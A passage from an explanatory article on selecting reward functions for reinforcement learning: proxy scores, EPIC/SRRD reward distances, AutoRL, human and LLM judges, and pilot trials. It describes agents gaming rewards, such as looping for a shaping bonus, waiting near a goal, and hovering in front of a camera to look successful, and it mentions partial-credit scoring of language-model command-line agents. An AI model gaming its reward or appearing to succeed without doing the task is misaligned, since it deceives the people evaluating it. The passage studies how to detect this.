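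Zhao and colleagues also report how good the reward was after each stage:

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| After the rules | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| After the short runs | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| After the full runs | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Most of the gain in success came from the short runs. The full runs reduced collisions but increased timeouts, and their effect on success was smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.6 points.

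These results show that tests that use less compute can lead to a good reward, but not that they rank candidates correctly, which the method assumes. Zhao and colleagues propose checking this assumption with rank correlations between the stages, which should exceed 0.5. The evidence they present, however, is that scores have similar distributions in each stage, which can be true even when the rankings differ. For example, three candidates that score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in short runs and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in full runs have identical distributions but opposite rankings.

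The rules stage adds a new proxy, because it can test a reward only on recorded journeys. Suppose the recordings from the corridor show agents that walk to the goal, agents that turn back at cell 5 and agents that never leave the start. Candidate A, with its bonus of 0.5 on every entry to cell 5, gives these journeys undiscounted totals of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. It ranks them perfectly and passes. No recorded agent loops, so the test can't show that looping gives the highest total.

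A full run at the end would rule out candidate A if a better candidate had also survived the screening. It is unclear how many candidates EvoNav trains in full, because the paper describes the final group as a small subset but its pseudocode trains all eight. The language model then produces the final ranking from success, journey time, path length and distance from people, so the choice also depends on how it weighs these against each other.

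A designer can check a screening test by fully training a few of the candidates it rejected. Suppose a search screens 40 rewards and keeps eight for full training. Adding four of the 32 rejects, chosen at random, would raise the number of full runs from eight to 12. If eight of the rejects are better than the eventual winner, the sample has a 70% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is better, the chance is 12.5%, so a small audit can reveal a bad screening test but will probably miss a single lost reward.

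### When early comparisons become reliable

How long to train before comparing rewards depends on what the policy can already do. If a robot never touches a cabinet handle, its results give no information about which reward best teaches it to pull. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RHYVE* with three candidate rewards for a robot arm opening a cabinet.

They saved a partly trained policy at several points, called checkpoints, and made copies of it. Each copy trained briefly on a different reward, and all of them then took the same task test. Starting from identical copies removes differences in luck before the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues repeated each comparison and recorded the most frequent winner. In the table, P, Q and R are the three rewards, and the percentages show how often the winner won:

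| Checkpoint | 50 more updates | 100 more | 200 more | 400 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | P (75%) | P (50%) | P (50%) | P (50%) |
| 1,000 | Q (100%) | R (50%) | R (100%) | R (100%) |
| 1,500 | Q (75%) | Q (100%) | R (50%) | R (100%) |
| 2,000 | Q (50%) | Q (50%) | R (50%) | R (100%) |

At checkpoint 500, P usually came first, but by a negligible margin, and it never won again. Wu and colleagues call a comparison informative if the same reward wins at least 75% of the time by a clear margin. By that standard, no comparison at checkpoint 500 was informative. Comparisons of 50 or 100 updates first became informative at checkpoint 1,500, and longer ones at checkpoint 1,000.

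An informative comparison can still be a poor guide to the final result. At checkpoint 1,500, Q won every time after 100 updates and R won every time after 400. Both results met the standard, but the designer's choice of reward would have depended on how long the copies trained. Repeating a short comparison shows whether its result is stable, but not whether a longer comparison would give the same result.

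This could also be a problem for ORSO and EvoNav, though the tasks differ. In its first slices of training, ORSO compares policies that have just started learning. EvoNav's short runs last less than a thousandth as long as its full ones and always start from an untrained policy.

Comparisons also became less reliable with more candidates. With three or five rewards on the cabinet task, the test always identified the best one. With ten, it did so only half the time, and the testing took about 98 minutes instead of 29.

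Wu and colleagues conclude that the best reward can change during training. In their main experiment, the robot trained on a dense reward for 50 epochs, then switched to one closer to the task. Its peak success averaged 0.389 over eight seeds, compared with 0.215 for training on the second reward throughout. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). When the single-reward version received as much extra training as the comparisons had used, its peak rose to 0.339, so the extra training accounts for about 70% of the gap. Final success differed more, at 0.163 with the switch and 0.019 for the single reward with extra training.

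The switch also seems to have come long before the first informative checkpoint, so the comparisons can't have determined its timing directly. Three rules that automatically changed the reward in response to recent scores peaked between 0.05 and 0.11, worse than using a single reward. These results show that acting on early comparisons can be worse than ignoring them, but they don't test ORSO, which keeps a separate policy for each reward.

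### Adjusting the reward during training

A gradient method trains one policy, without separate candidates, and keeps adjusting the reward to make the next policy update more useful. Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh described such a method in 2018. In their method, a neural network with weights η produces an extra reward at each step, called the intrinsic reward, and the policy, with weights θ, trains on the task reward plus the intrinsic reward.

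Each round has two updates. The first improves the policy on the combined reward:

θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the combined return with respect to θ)

The new weights θ′ depend on η, because η helped determine the reward. The second update uses the chain rule to find how a change in η would have altered the task return J of the new policy:

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

The method then moves η in the direction that raises J. Suppose each network has a single weight, raising η by one unit would have raised θ′ by 0.1, and raising θ′ by one unit raises J by 2. Raising η by one unit would then have raised J by about 0.2, so the method increases η. With many weights, the same calculation gives a direction for all of them at once. The designer needs one longer, more complicated training run instead of one run per candidate.

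The new proxy is the task return after a single policy update, which can mislead when a reward takes longer to improve the return. In Singh and colleagues' experiment where the boxes stayed empty for half of the agent's life, no single update during that half could have changed how much the agent ate, so the gradient of fitness would have been zero. Their exhaustive search found the useful reward because it scored each agent's whole life. Similarly, the reward called Slow would show no benefit after one update during its first slices, so a method that looks only one update ahead might change it into something more like Fast.

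In 2023, Dhawal Gupta and colleagues proposed a way to look further ahead. They train the policy until it nearly stops changing, then use implicit differentiation to calculate how the end point of training would move if the reward changed, without retracing every update. Each change to the reward therefore needs much more training, and the result is only as good as the approximation that training has finished.

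Gradient methods also train on the task return, rather than only using it to choose between reward functions. They use it to adjust the reward after every policy update, and Zheng, Oh and Singh's version also uses it to train the policy directly. If a humanoid can get a high task return for running by rolling instead, these updates can make the intrinsic reward encourage rolling. MacDermott's argument for selection does not cover that case.

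### Comparing rewards without training

The test that takes the least compute measures how similar a candidate reward is to the task reward, without any training. A simple correlation is inadequate because potential-based shaping can change every reward value without changing the optimal policies. Adam Gleave and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) explain and extend EPIC in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*.

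EPIC first removes any shaping from both rewards. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the standardised reward is

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the average runs over randomly drawn actions A and states S and S′. If a designer adds a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the part of the average that starts from s′ subtracts γΦ(s′), and the part that starts from s adds Φ(s) back. Everything left over is an average potential, and these averages cancel. A reward therefore has the same standardised form with or without the shaping.

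EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together perfectly and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the distance.

The corridor shows why this is the wrong measure for choosing a training reward. For the distances below, every jump between the 11 cells is equally likely. Each bonus is for entering cell 5, and the discount factor is 0.99.

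| Training reward | EPIC distance from the task reward | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0 | Learns nothing until it reaches the goal by luck |
| With the ideal potential | 0 | Finds the right direction after trying each action once |
| With the potential from the misread map | 0 | Early rewards discourage it from approaching the goal |
| With a bonus of 0.01 | 0.005 | Best policy walks to the goal |
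| With a bonus of 0.1 | 0.05 | Best policy loops forever |
| With a bonus of 0.5 | 0.24 | Best policy loops forever |

EPIC treats the top three rewards as identical, yet an agent learns almost immediately with one of them and another leads it the wrong way. In these rewards, the potential-based shaping helps or hinders learning, and EPIC removes that shaping before comparing them. If a designer ranked candidates by their EPIC distance from the unshaped task reward, that reward would always come first or tie for first, even though the designer was looking for another one because it is sparse.

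A small distance is also weak protection against loops. A bonus of 0.1 barely changes the correlation, because it affects only the moves into one cell, but a looping agent can collect it repeatedly. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove for their own distance that the difference in performance between the two rewards' optimal policies vanishes as the distance approaches zero. The bonus of 0.01 fits that pattern under EPIC. However, a designer would need to know how small the distance must be, and a result about optimal policies doesn't show how long a learner takes to find them.

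### When the data covers few moves

EPIC also has a practical problem because it needs a reward for every possible jump between states. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of these jumps, and the rewards for the rest may be arbitrary or undefined. Nyanhongo and colleagues use the term "transition sparsity" for data that covers few of the possible jumps. This differs from a sparse reward because it can occur even when the jumps in the data often earn a reward.

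The effect appears in a test with eight states and random shaping, where every standardised reward should be about zero. With complete data, EPIC gave zero every time. The standard deviation of its results was 2.84 with a third of the moves missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. EPIC divides by the number of moves that complete data would contain, so each missing move distorts the average.

Their replacement, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), calculates its averages mostly from moves that follow on from those in the data and adds further terms to cancel the remaining shaping. They prove that if the data contains nearly all such moves, the worst-case error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's. In tests on two 20 × 20 environments, SRRD was better than EPIC at recognising that two samples came from equivalent rewards. They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward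 came from, in seven settings including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons.

No agent learned from the compared rewards in these tests, so the tests measure how well a distance identifies similar rewards, not how well an agent learns from them. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest using distances to screen rewards before training and to find alternatives to a sparse reward that have the same optimal policies but are easier to learn from. A distance can confirm that two rewards are equivalent but not show which is easier to learn from, because the ideal potential and the one from the misread map are both at distance zero. The designer still has to train an agent on each to find out which works.

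## What happens when the unshaped return is too sparse to rank candidates?

Unless some of the agents trained on the candidate rewards manage to do the task, the designer cannot tell which reward works. If they all fail, every task return is zero, so the candidates cannot be ranked.

A task reward can be too sparse to train on but still good enough for choosing between candidates. In the maze, an agent trained only on the exit reward would probably never find the exit. But the policy trained to approach the exit found it 93 times in 100, so counting exits was enough to pick that candidate. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* has a real example in its UnlockPickup task, where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. None of 20 agents trained on the task reward alone solved it, but eight of 20 did when trained with a reward that the researchers had chosen by success rate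 on this task and one other.

Whether a yes-or-no success test can guide a reward search depends on how often the trained policies succeed and how many episodes the designer runs. Eureka chose its cabinet reward with such a test, so *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) is too general in claiming that a search guided only by such a test is ineffective because success is usually rare. On some two-handed tasks, though, Chang and colleagues found that the searches they compared with R2E made no meaningful progress.

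### Sixteen policies and no successes

Suppose each of 16 trained policies succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the designer tests each for 50 episodes. That makes 800 episodes, and the chance that all of them fail is

0.999^800 ≈ 0.45

| Success rate of every policy | Chance that one policy scores zero | Chance that all 16 score zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 2% |
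| 1% | 61% | 0.03% |

In the other 55% of cases, at least one policy succeeds at least once. A single success gives a policy a measured rate of 2%, 20 times its true rate, and ranks it above policies that are just as good.

Luck also dominates when one candidate is better than the rest. If one policy succeeds 1% of the time and the other 15 succeed 0.1% of the time, the best one ranks first only about 32% of the time after 50 episodes each, with ties broken at random. A score of zero is also weak evidence that a policy is poor, since one that succeeds in nearly 6% of episodes still has a 5% chance of failing all 50.

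The simplest remedy is to run more episodes. With 3,000 episodes, a policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The designer can also count successes during training, which takes no extra episodes. A million training steps in the maze contain at least 5,000 episodes, so an agent with the same success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once during training. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* scored its candidates by their average success rate throughout training. Like Booth and colleagues' score, this favours rewards that agents learn from quickly.

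Neither method changes what counts as success, so both keep the task return's full protection against proxy optimisation. But they can't help if the policies never succeed.

### AutoRL with an easy yes-or-no score

AutoRL, whose budget of 1,000 agents came up in the discussion of cost, has used both a yes-or-no score and a graded one. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, first used it to train a robot to drive around an office building. In one task, the robot had to reach a nearby goal. Its shaped reward was a weighted sum of six terms:

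- a constant for each step
- the distance to the goal
- collisions
- turning speed
- the distance to the nearest obstacle
- a bonus for arriving

AutoRL searched for the six weights, and the score was whether the robot reached the goal. In a second task, the robot had to follow a path, and the score was the share of waypoints it reached.

The first 100 agents trained with random weights. After that, AutoRL used the finished agents' scores to choose new weights. The navigation search did this with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws new weights from around the ones that scored best. In their later work on simulated bodies, Faust and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of untested weights θ from the scores of similar weights. It gives each prediction a mean μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ). In its standard form, the search then tries

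next θ = arg max [μ(θ) + κ × σ(θ)]

where κ sets how strongly the search favours weights it knows little about. If every agent so far has scored zero, the predicted mean is the same everywhere. The search can then only pick the weights it is most uncertain about, which spreads the trials around much as random guessing would. CMA-ES has a similar problem, because it has no best weights to draw from.

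Faust and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no score was enough to rank candidates in the navigation work because the robot had varied goals, many of them easy, such as a nearby goal with few obstacles in the way. Even a poor policy reached some of them.

The agent trained with AutoRL's reward scored 0.90 on reaching goals, compared with 0.54 for a hand-tuned agent. On path following, the scores were 0.56 and 0.26. The difference was smaller in three buildings the robot had not trained in. There, the AutoRL agent succeeded in 89% of goal-reaching tests and 98.7% of path-following tests, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% for the hand-tuned agent. The robot had more time in these tests, which probably helped the hand-tuned agent, because that agent kept switching between driving forwards and backwards.

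The selected reward for reaching goals has an apparent loophole. At face value, its weights give an agent that stays two metres from both the goal and the nearest obstacle

0.671 × 2 − 0.333 × 2 − 0.446 = 0.23

per step. Over 100 steps that is 23, compared with a bonus of about 16 for arriving. If arriving ends the episode, an agent would earn more by waiting near the goal. The trained policy evidently didn't do this, so a search that counted arrivals had no reason to reject the reward.

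AutoRL's second stage kept the winning reward and searched for the best neural network size. Chiang and colleagues scored this stage by the shaped return instead of by arrivals. The shaped return ranks agents easily because it is dense, but a larger network that learned to wait near the goal would have scored well. The final policies did well in the new buildings, so this choice seems to have done no harm here. Counting arrivals in both stages would have avoided the risk.

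### When a humanoid can't stand up

A yes-or-no score for standing would have counted most agents equally as failures on Humanoid Standup, in which a simulated body lying on the ground has to get up. Faust and colleagues put standing at about 1.4 metres, and few of their 1,000 agents reached it. Many stopped improving at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or get onto one knee.

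AutoRL therefore scored Standup by the height reached and the three locomotion tasks by distance travelled. For each task, it adjusted the weights on up to four parts of the standard reward: progress, effort, impacts and staying alive. A graded score such as height ranks an agent that kneels above one that only sits up, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much height is worth compared with effort.

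The largest gain over tuning the learner's settings was 489%, on Humanoid with SAC. The paper also reports a 64% gain on Humanoid, apparently with PPO. Both gains are in the graded score itself, so they show that the search could use the score, but not that the humanoid moved as a person would want.

The results were less satisfactory on Standup, where none of the policies chosen by height fully stood up. The best rose to a steady crouch just above kneeling. One policy did stand, but it then repeatedly fell over and stood up again. Faust and colleagues had selected that policy by the standard return, which combines height with effort, impacts and staying alive.

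### The risk of a graded score

A graded score can restore the ranking, but it may itself be a spurious proxy. Suppose one reward trains a humanoid to crouch at 0.9 metres in every episode. Another trains it to stand at 1.4 metres in one episode out of ten and lie at 0.3 metres in the rest, for an average of 0.41. A search that uses average height keeps the first reward, although only the second has taught the humanoid to stand. Faust and colleagues argue that such a score reaches the true objective in the limit. That is true at the top of the scale, but a crouch isn't necessarily a step towards standing.

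*Terminal-RSI* (2026) measured a similar problem in training language-model agents to carry out tasks on the command line. The reward gave partial credit for each check an agent passed. In 4,352 recorded attempts, failed attempts earned 50.09% of all the reward, and 48 of them had passed every check for the scenario. The researchers changed the reward so that every failure scores less than 1 and every success scores at least 1.

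This was a training reward, and the same rule can rank policies wrongly if a designer compares them by their average score. Suppose one policy never succeeds but gets 0.9 in partial credit in every episode. Another succeeds in 40% of episodes, scoring 1.9 in those and 0.1 in the rest. The second policy averages 0.82, so it ranks below the first.

The designer can avoid this by comparing success rates first and using partial credit only when the success rates are too close to separate. Zhao and colleagues' rules for ranking recorded journeys also put success first. A single lucky success shouldn't count as a difference, though, because the search would then be ranking candidates by luck again.

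It is also safer to use the graded score only to guide the early rounds and to require real success from the final winner. If height is misleading, the search then wastes training runs and ends without a winner, whereas also using height for the final choice would select a crouching humanoid with a high score.

### Easier tasks and better starting points

Other remedies keep success as the score but make it less rare. One is to test the policies on easier versions of the task, like the nearby goals in the navigation work. Suppose a fifth of the test goals are close, and a weak policy reaches half of those and none of the others. It succeeds in 10% of episodes, so its chance of scoring zero in 50 episodes is about 0.5%. Easier versions can also help with training. If the maze takes ten exact moves, random movement finds the exit in about one in a million episodes, but in about one in 256 if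 the episodes start four moves from the exit.

Ranking candidates on easier versions of the task keeps much of the protection because the agent still has to reach the goal. But the ranking may be different on harder versions. A robot that drives straight at its goal will do well when the goal is close and get stuck behind walls when it isn't. Booth and colleagues saw this in Hungry Thirsty, where far fewer of the hand-written rewards worked when the food and water were in opposite corners. The designer should therefore report scores separately for each level of difficulty and move to harder levels as the policies improve.

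Another option is to start every candidate from the same partly trained policy, one that already succeeds occasionally. Both AutoRL papers mention that their method could be combined with this or with tasks that gradually get harder, but neither tested either combination. The closest evidence is from Wu and colleagues' cabinet experiments, where brief comparisons were uninformative until the starting policy had trained for long enough.

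The test of success is then unchanged, but it measures only how well each reward improves this starting policy. The winning reward may be useless to an untrained agent. If the starting policy came from a person's demonstrations, the policies trained on every candidate may also inherit that person's way of doing the task. A designer who wants to train again on the winning reward should use the same starting policy or run a new comparison.

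A third option changes only the information the proposer receives. Two policies can both score zero even if one brings the robot's hand close to the object and the other never moves the hand. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) still score candidates by the task's own metric, such as success rate for robot hands. But they also save each candidate's training curves and error messages, and a language-model agent can look through all of them before writing the next rewards. In a rival search they examined, 77% of 684 candidates neither beat the best one so far nor appeared in a later prompt, so the search made no further use of them.

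With equal budgets, their system's average success rate on ten two-handed tasks was 29.9% above the average of the rival searches. Across seven different changes, removing parts of the system lost an average of about a third of the gain on manipulation tasks. These results don't isolate the effect of the training curves, but the approach is attractive because the candidates still have to pass the original test. Chang and colleagues give an example of this approach in pot lifting, where the language model wrote a reward that worked after it was shown earlier failures.

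### Asking people which failure is better

A person watching two policies can often say which is closer to doing the task, even if neither succeeds. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, used this in place of Eureka's task score. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes six rewards and the system trains a policy on each. A person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst, and GPT-4 uses the two rewards behind them to write the next six. Choosing the best of six takes five comparisons, and choosing the worst of the remaining five takes four. With four more to pick an overall winner from the five rounds, the total is

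5 × (5 + 4) + 4 = 49 comparisons

Yu and colleagues first tested the method without people, using the task score to pick the best and worst policies but never showing the score to GPT-4. The results on nine Isaac Gym tasks were about as good as Eureka's with the same number of rewards. Volunteers then picked the policies on five of the tasks. On all five, the reported scores were higher than those of a search without feedback, but on three the difference was tiny compared with the spread between runs.

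In the most useful experiment here, the goal was a humanoid that jumps like a real person. A simple score could be how far the body gets off the ground, but many policies got off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer passed over these jumps and chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. That humanoid failed by the simple score, but after several more rounds it bent both legs and jumped. Yu and colleagues report that rewards for the one-legged jump improved little in later rounds. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final jump to the best one from a search without feedback. That comparison doesn't show how a search guided by height would have done, and only two volunteers took part in the jumping search.

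Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, used more people. After each round of 16 rewards, ten evaluators each compared 20 pairs of videos and ticked boxes for what they liked or wanted improved. The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and the ratings decided which rewards survived. They ran the same search with an automatic score for comparison, and also ran both versions of Eureka. New evaluators then rated the best policies from each search:

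| Task | REvolve, human votes | REvolve, automatic score | Eureka, human votes | Eureka, automatic score | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1529 | 1499 | 1411 | 1397 |
| Humanoid running | 1586 | 1514 | 1557 | 1434 | 1407 |
| Robot hand opening a door | 1594 | 1524 | 1522 | 1443 | 1415 |

With human votes, REvolve led its automatic version by 46 to 72 Elo points, which on the usual scale means that evaluators would prefer its policies about 57% to 60% of the time. More surprisingly, the searches with human votes also did better on the automatic score. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback gave too little information for the humanoid, where it was mostly speed, and for the hand, where it was the number of steps to success. The evaluators' comments also went into GPT-4's prompts, so the votes may not explain the whole gain. The results come from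 only two seeds.

Having people judge videos of the candidates can protect against faults that nobody thought to put in the score, such as a strange way of jumping. But people can judge only what the video shows. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a four-legged robot follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether it was obeying them. An agent can also learn to look successful without succeeding, like the one that hovered between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. If success can be measured at all, the winning candidate should still have to pass the task's own test.

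People's time also limits the search. Seven rounds of REvolve need about 1,400 comparisons, and Yu and colleagues' volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds.

### Automatic judges and novelty

A language model can replace the human judge. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that writes its own measures of success from a task description, and reports better policies than Eureka's. This removes the human work but probably gives less protection, because an error in the language model's interpretation of the task can affect both the reward and the measure meant to test it.

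*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) assumes that a racing-game search has no task score, since writing one can be as hard as writing a reward. Hazra and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who could write a good score could probably write a good reward. The argument is plausible for driving, where people find it hard to define good behaviour. It is much less convincing for the maze, where counting exits is far easier than finding a reward that teaches the route.

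A search could also stop ranking for a while and keep any reward whose policy does something new. If every humanoid so far has stayed on its back, a reward that gets one to roll onto its knees is worth keeping even if the task return is still zero. Novelty alone doesn't protect against proxy optimisation, because a new way of falling is also new behaviour. It is safe only for collecting varied candidates, from which the search then makes its final choice by task return.

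None of the studies discussed here used novelty to choose between rewards. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* tested it only as a training bonus for seeing new views. The bonus raised the number of agents that solved a locked-door task from 8 to 17 out of 20. With the bonus, none of the 20 agents solved UnlockPickup or the task held back from the search.

### A trial before the full search

Before running a full search, the designer can use a small trial to check whether a score can rank candidates. Training four very different candidates with three seeds each takes 12 runs, or 5% of the 240 in the maze search. The runs should be full length, since a policy that fails after a short run might succeed after a longer one.

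1. **Set the number of test episodes.** The designer decides on the lowest success rate, p, that would be worth noticing and tests each policy for at least 3/p episodes. For a rate of 5%, that is 60 episodes, which gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.
2. **Check that the scores are neither all zero nor all nearly perfect.** Both extremes leave little to rank.
3. **Compare the differences between candidates with the differences between seeds.** If V is the variance between the candidates' true average scores, v is the variance between seeds (including test noise), and S is the number of seeds per candidate, the reliability of the scores is

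V / (V + v/S)

Reliability is the expected correlation between the scores from two independent repeats of the comparison. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.10 and the search will train one policy per candidate. If the standard deviation between candidates is 0.20, the reliability is 0.8 and the ranking is useful. If it is 0.05, the reliability is 0.2 and most of the ranking is noise. Four candidates give only a rough estimate of reliability, but it is usually enough to tell these two cases apart.

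Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, made this kind of comparison with five rewards and five seeds on DoorKey-8×8, a gridworld with a key and a locked door. They attributed 96% of the variance (interval 66% to 100%) to the choice of reward. The success rate there is only 2.3% without shaping, but comparing success rates would still easily separate good rewards from bad ones.

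A score can be highly reliable over a varied set and still fail to rank the best few candidates. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, three finalists from CMA-ES scored between 0.68 and 0.71 during the search, and three from a random search scored between 0.51 and 0.61. On new seeds, all three from the random search outscored those from CMA-ES. The designer should plan to retest the finalists even if the trial goes well.

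When every policy in the trial scores zero, a designer can use the shaped returns to help find out why. Wang and colleagues train a policy for 500 episodes and apply two rules. If the average shaped return is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the agent may be collecting shaped reward without doing the task. If that average is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, the shaped reward may be too weak for the agent to learn from. The thresholds depend on the scale of the reward, so a designer would have to adjust them. The first rule also gave false alarms on running tasks with dense rewards.

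With these warnings in the prompt, a language model's revised rewards raised success on DoorKey-8×8 to 97.6%. The warnings may not account for much of the gain. A prompt that listed common faults without diagnosing any achieved much of the same gain, and choosing among four rewards with the same number of training episodes was also competitive.

The trial has to use policies trained on shaped rewards. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* ran a pilot with agents trained on the task reward, with or without the novelty bonus, and rejected two possible test tasks because the best result was below 0.05. The best result on UnlockPickup was 0.006, but the researchers kept that task because they had set no minimum for the tasks used in the search. The 0.05 minimum would have excluded UnlockPickup, where selection later worked.

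If the trial fails, the designer can repeat it with easier versions of the task or a graded score, then return to the original test once some policies succeed. If the designer still can't rank the candidates, they can restrict them to potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged, whether or not the candidates can be compared.
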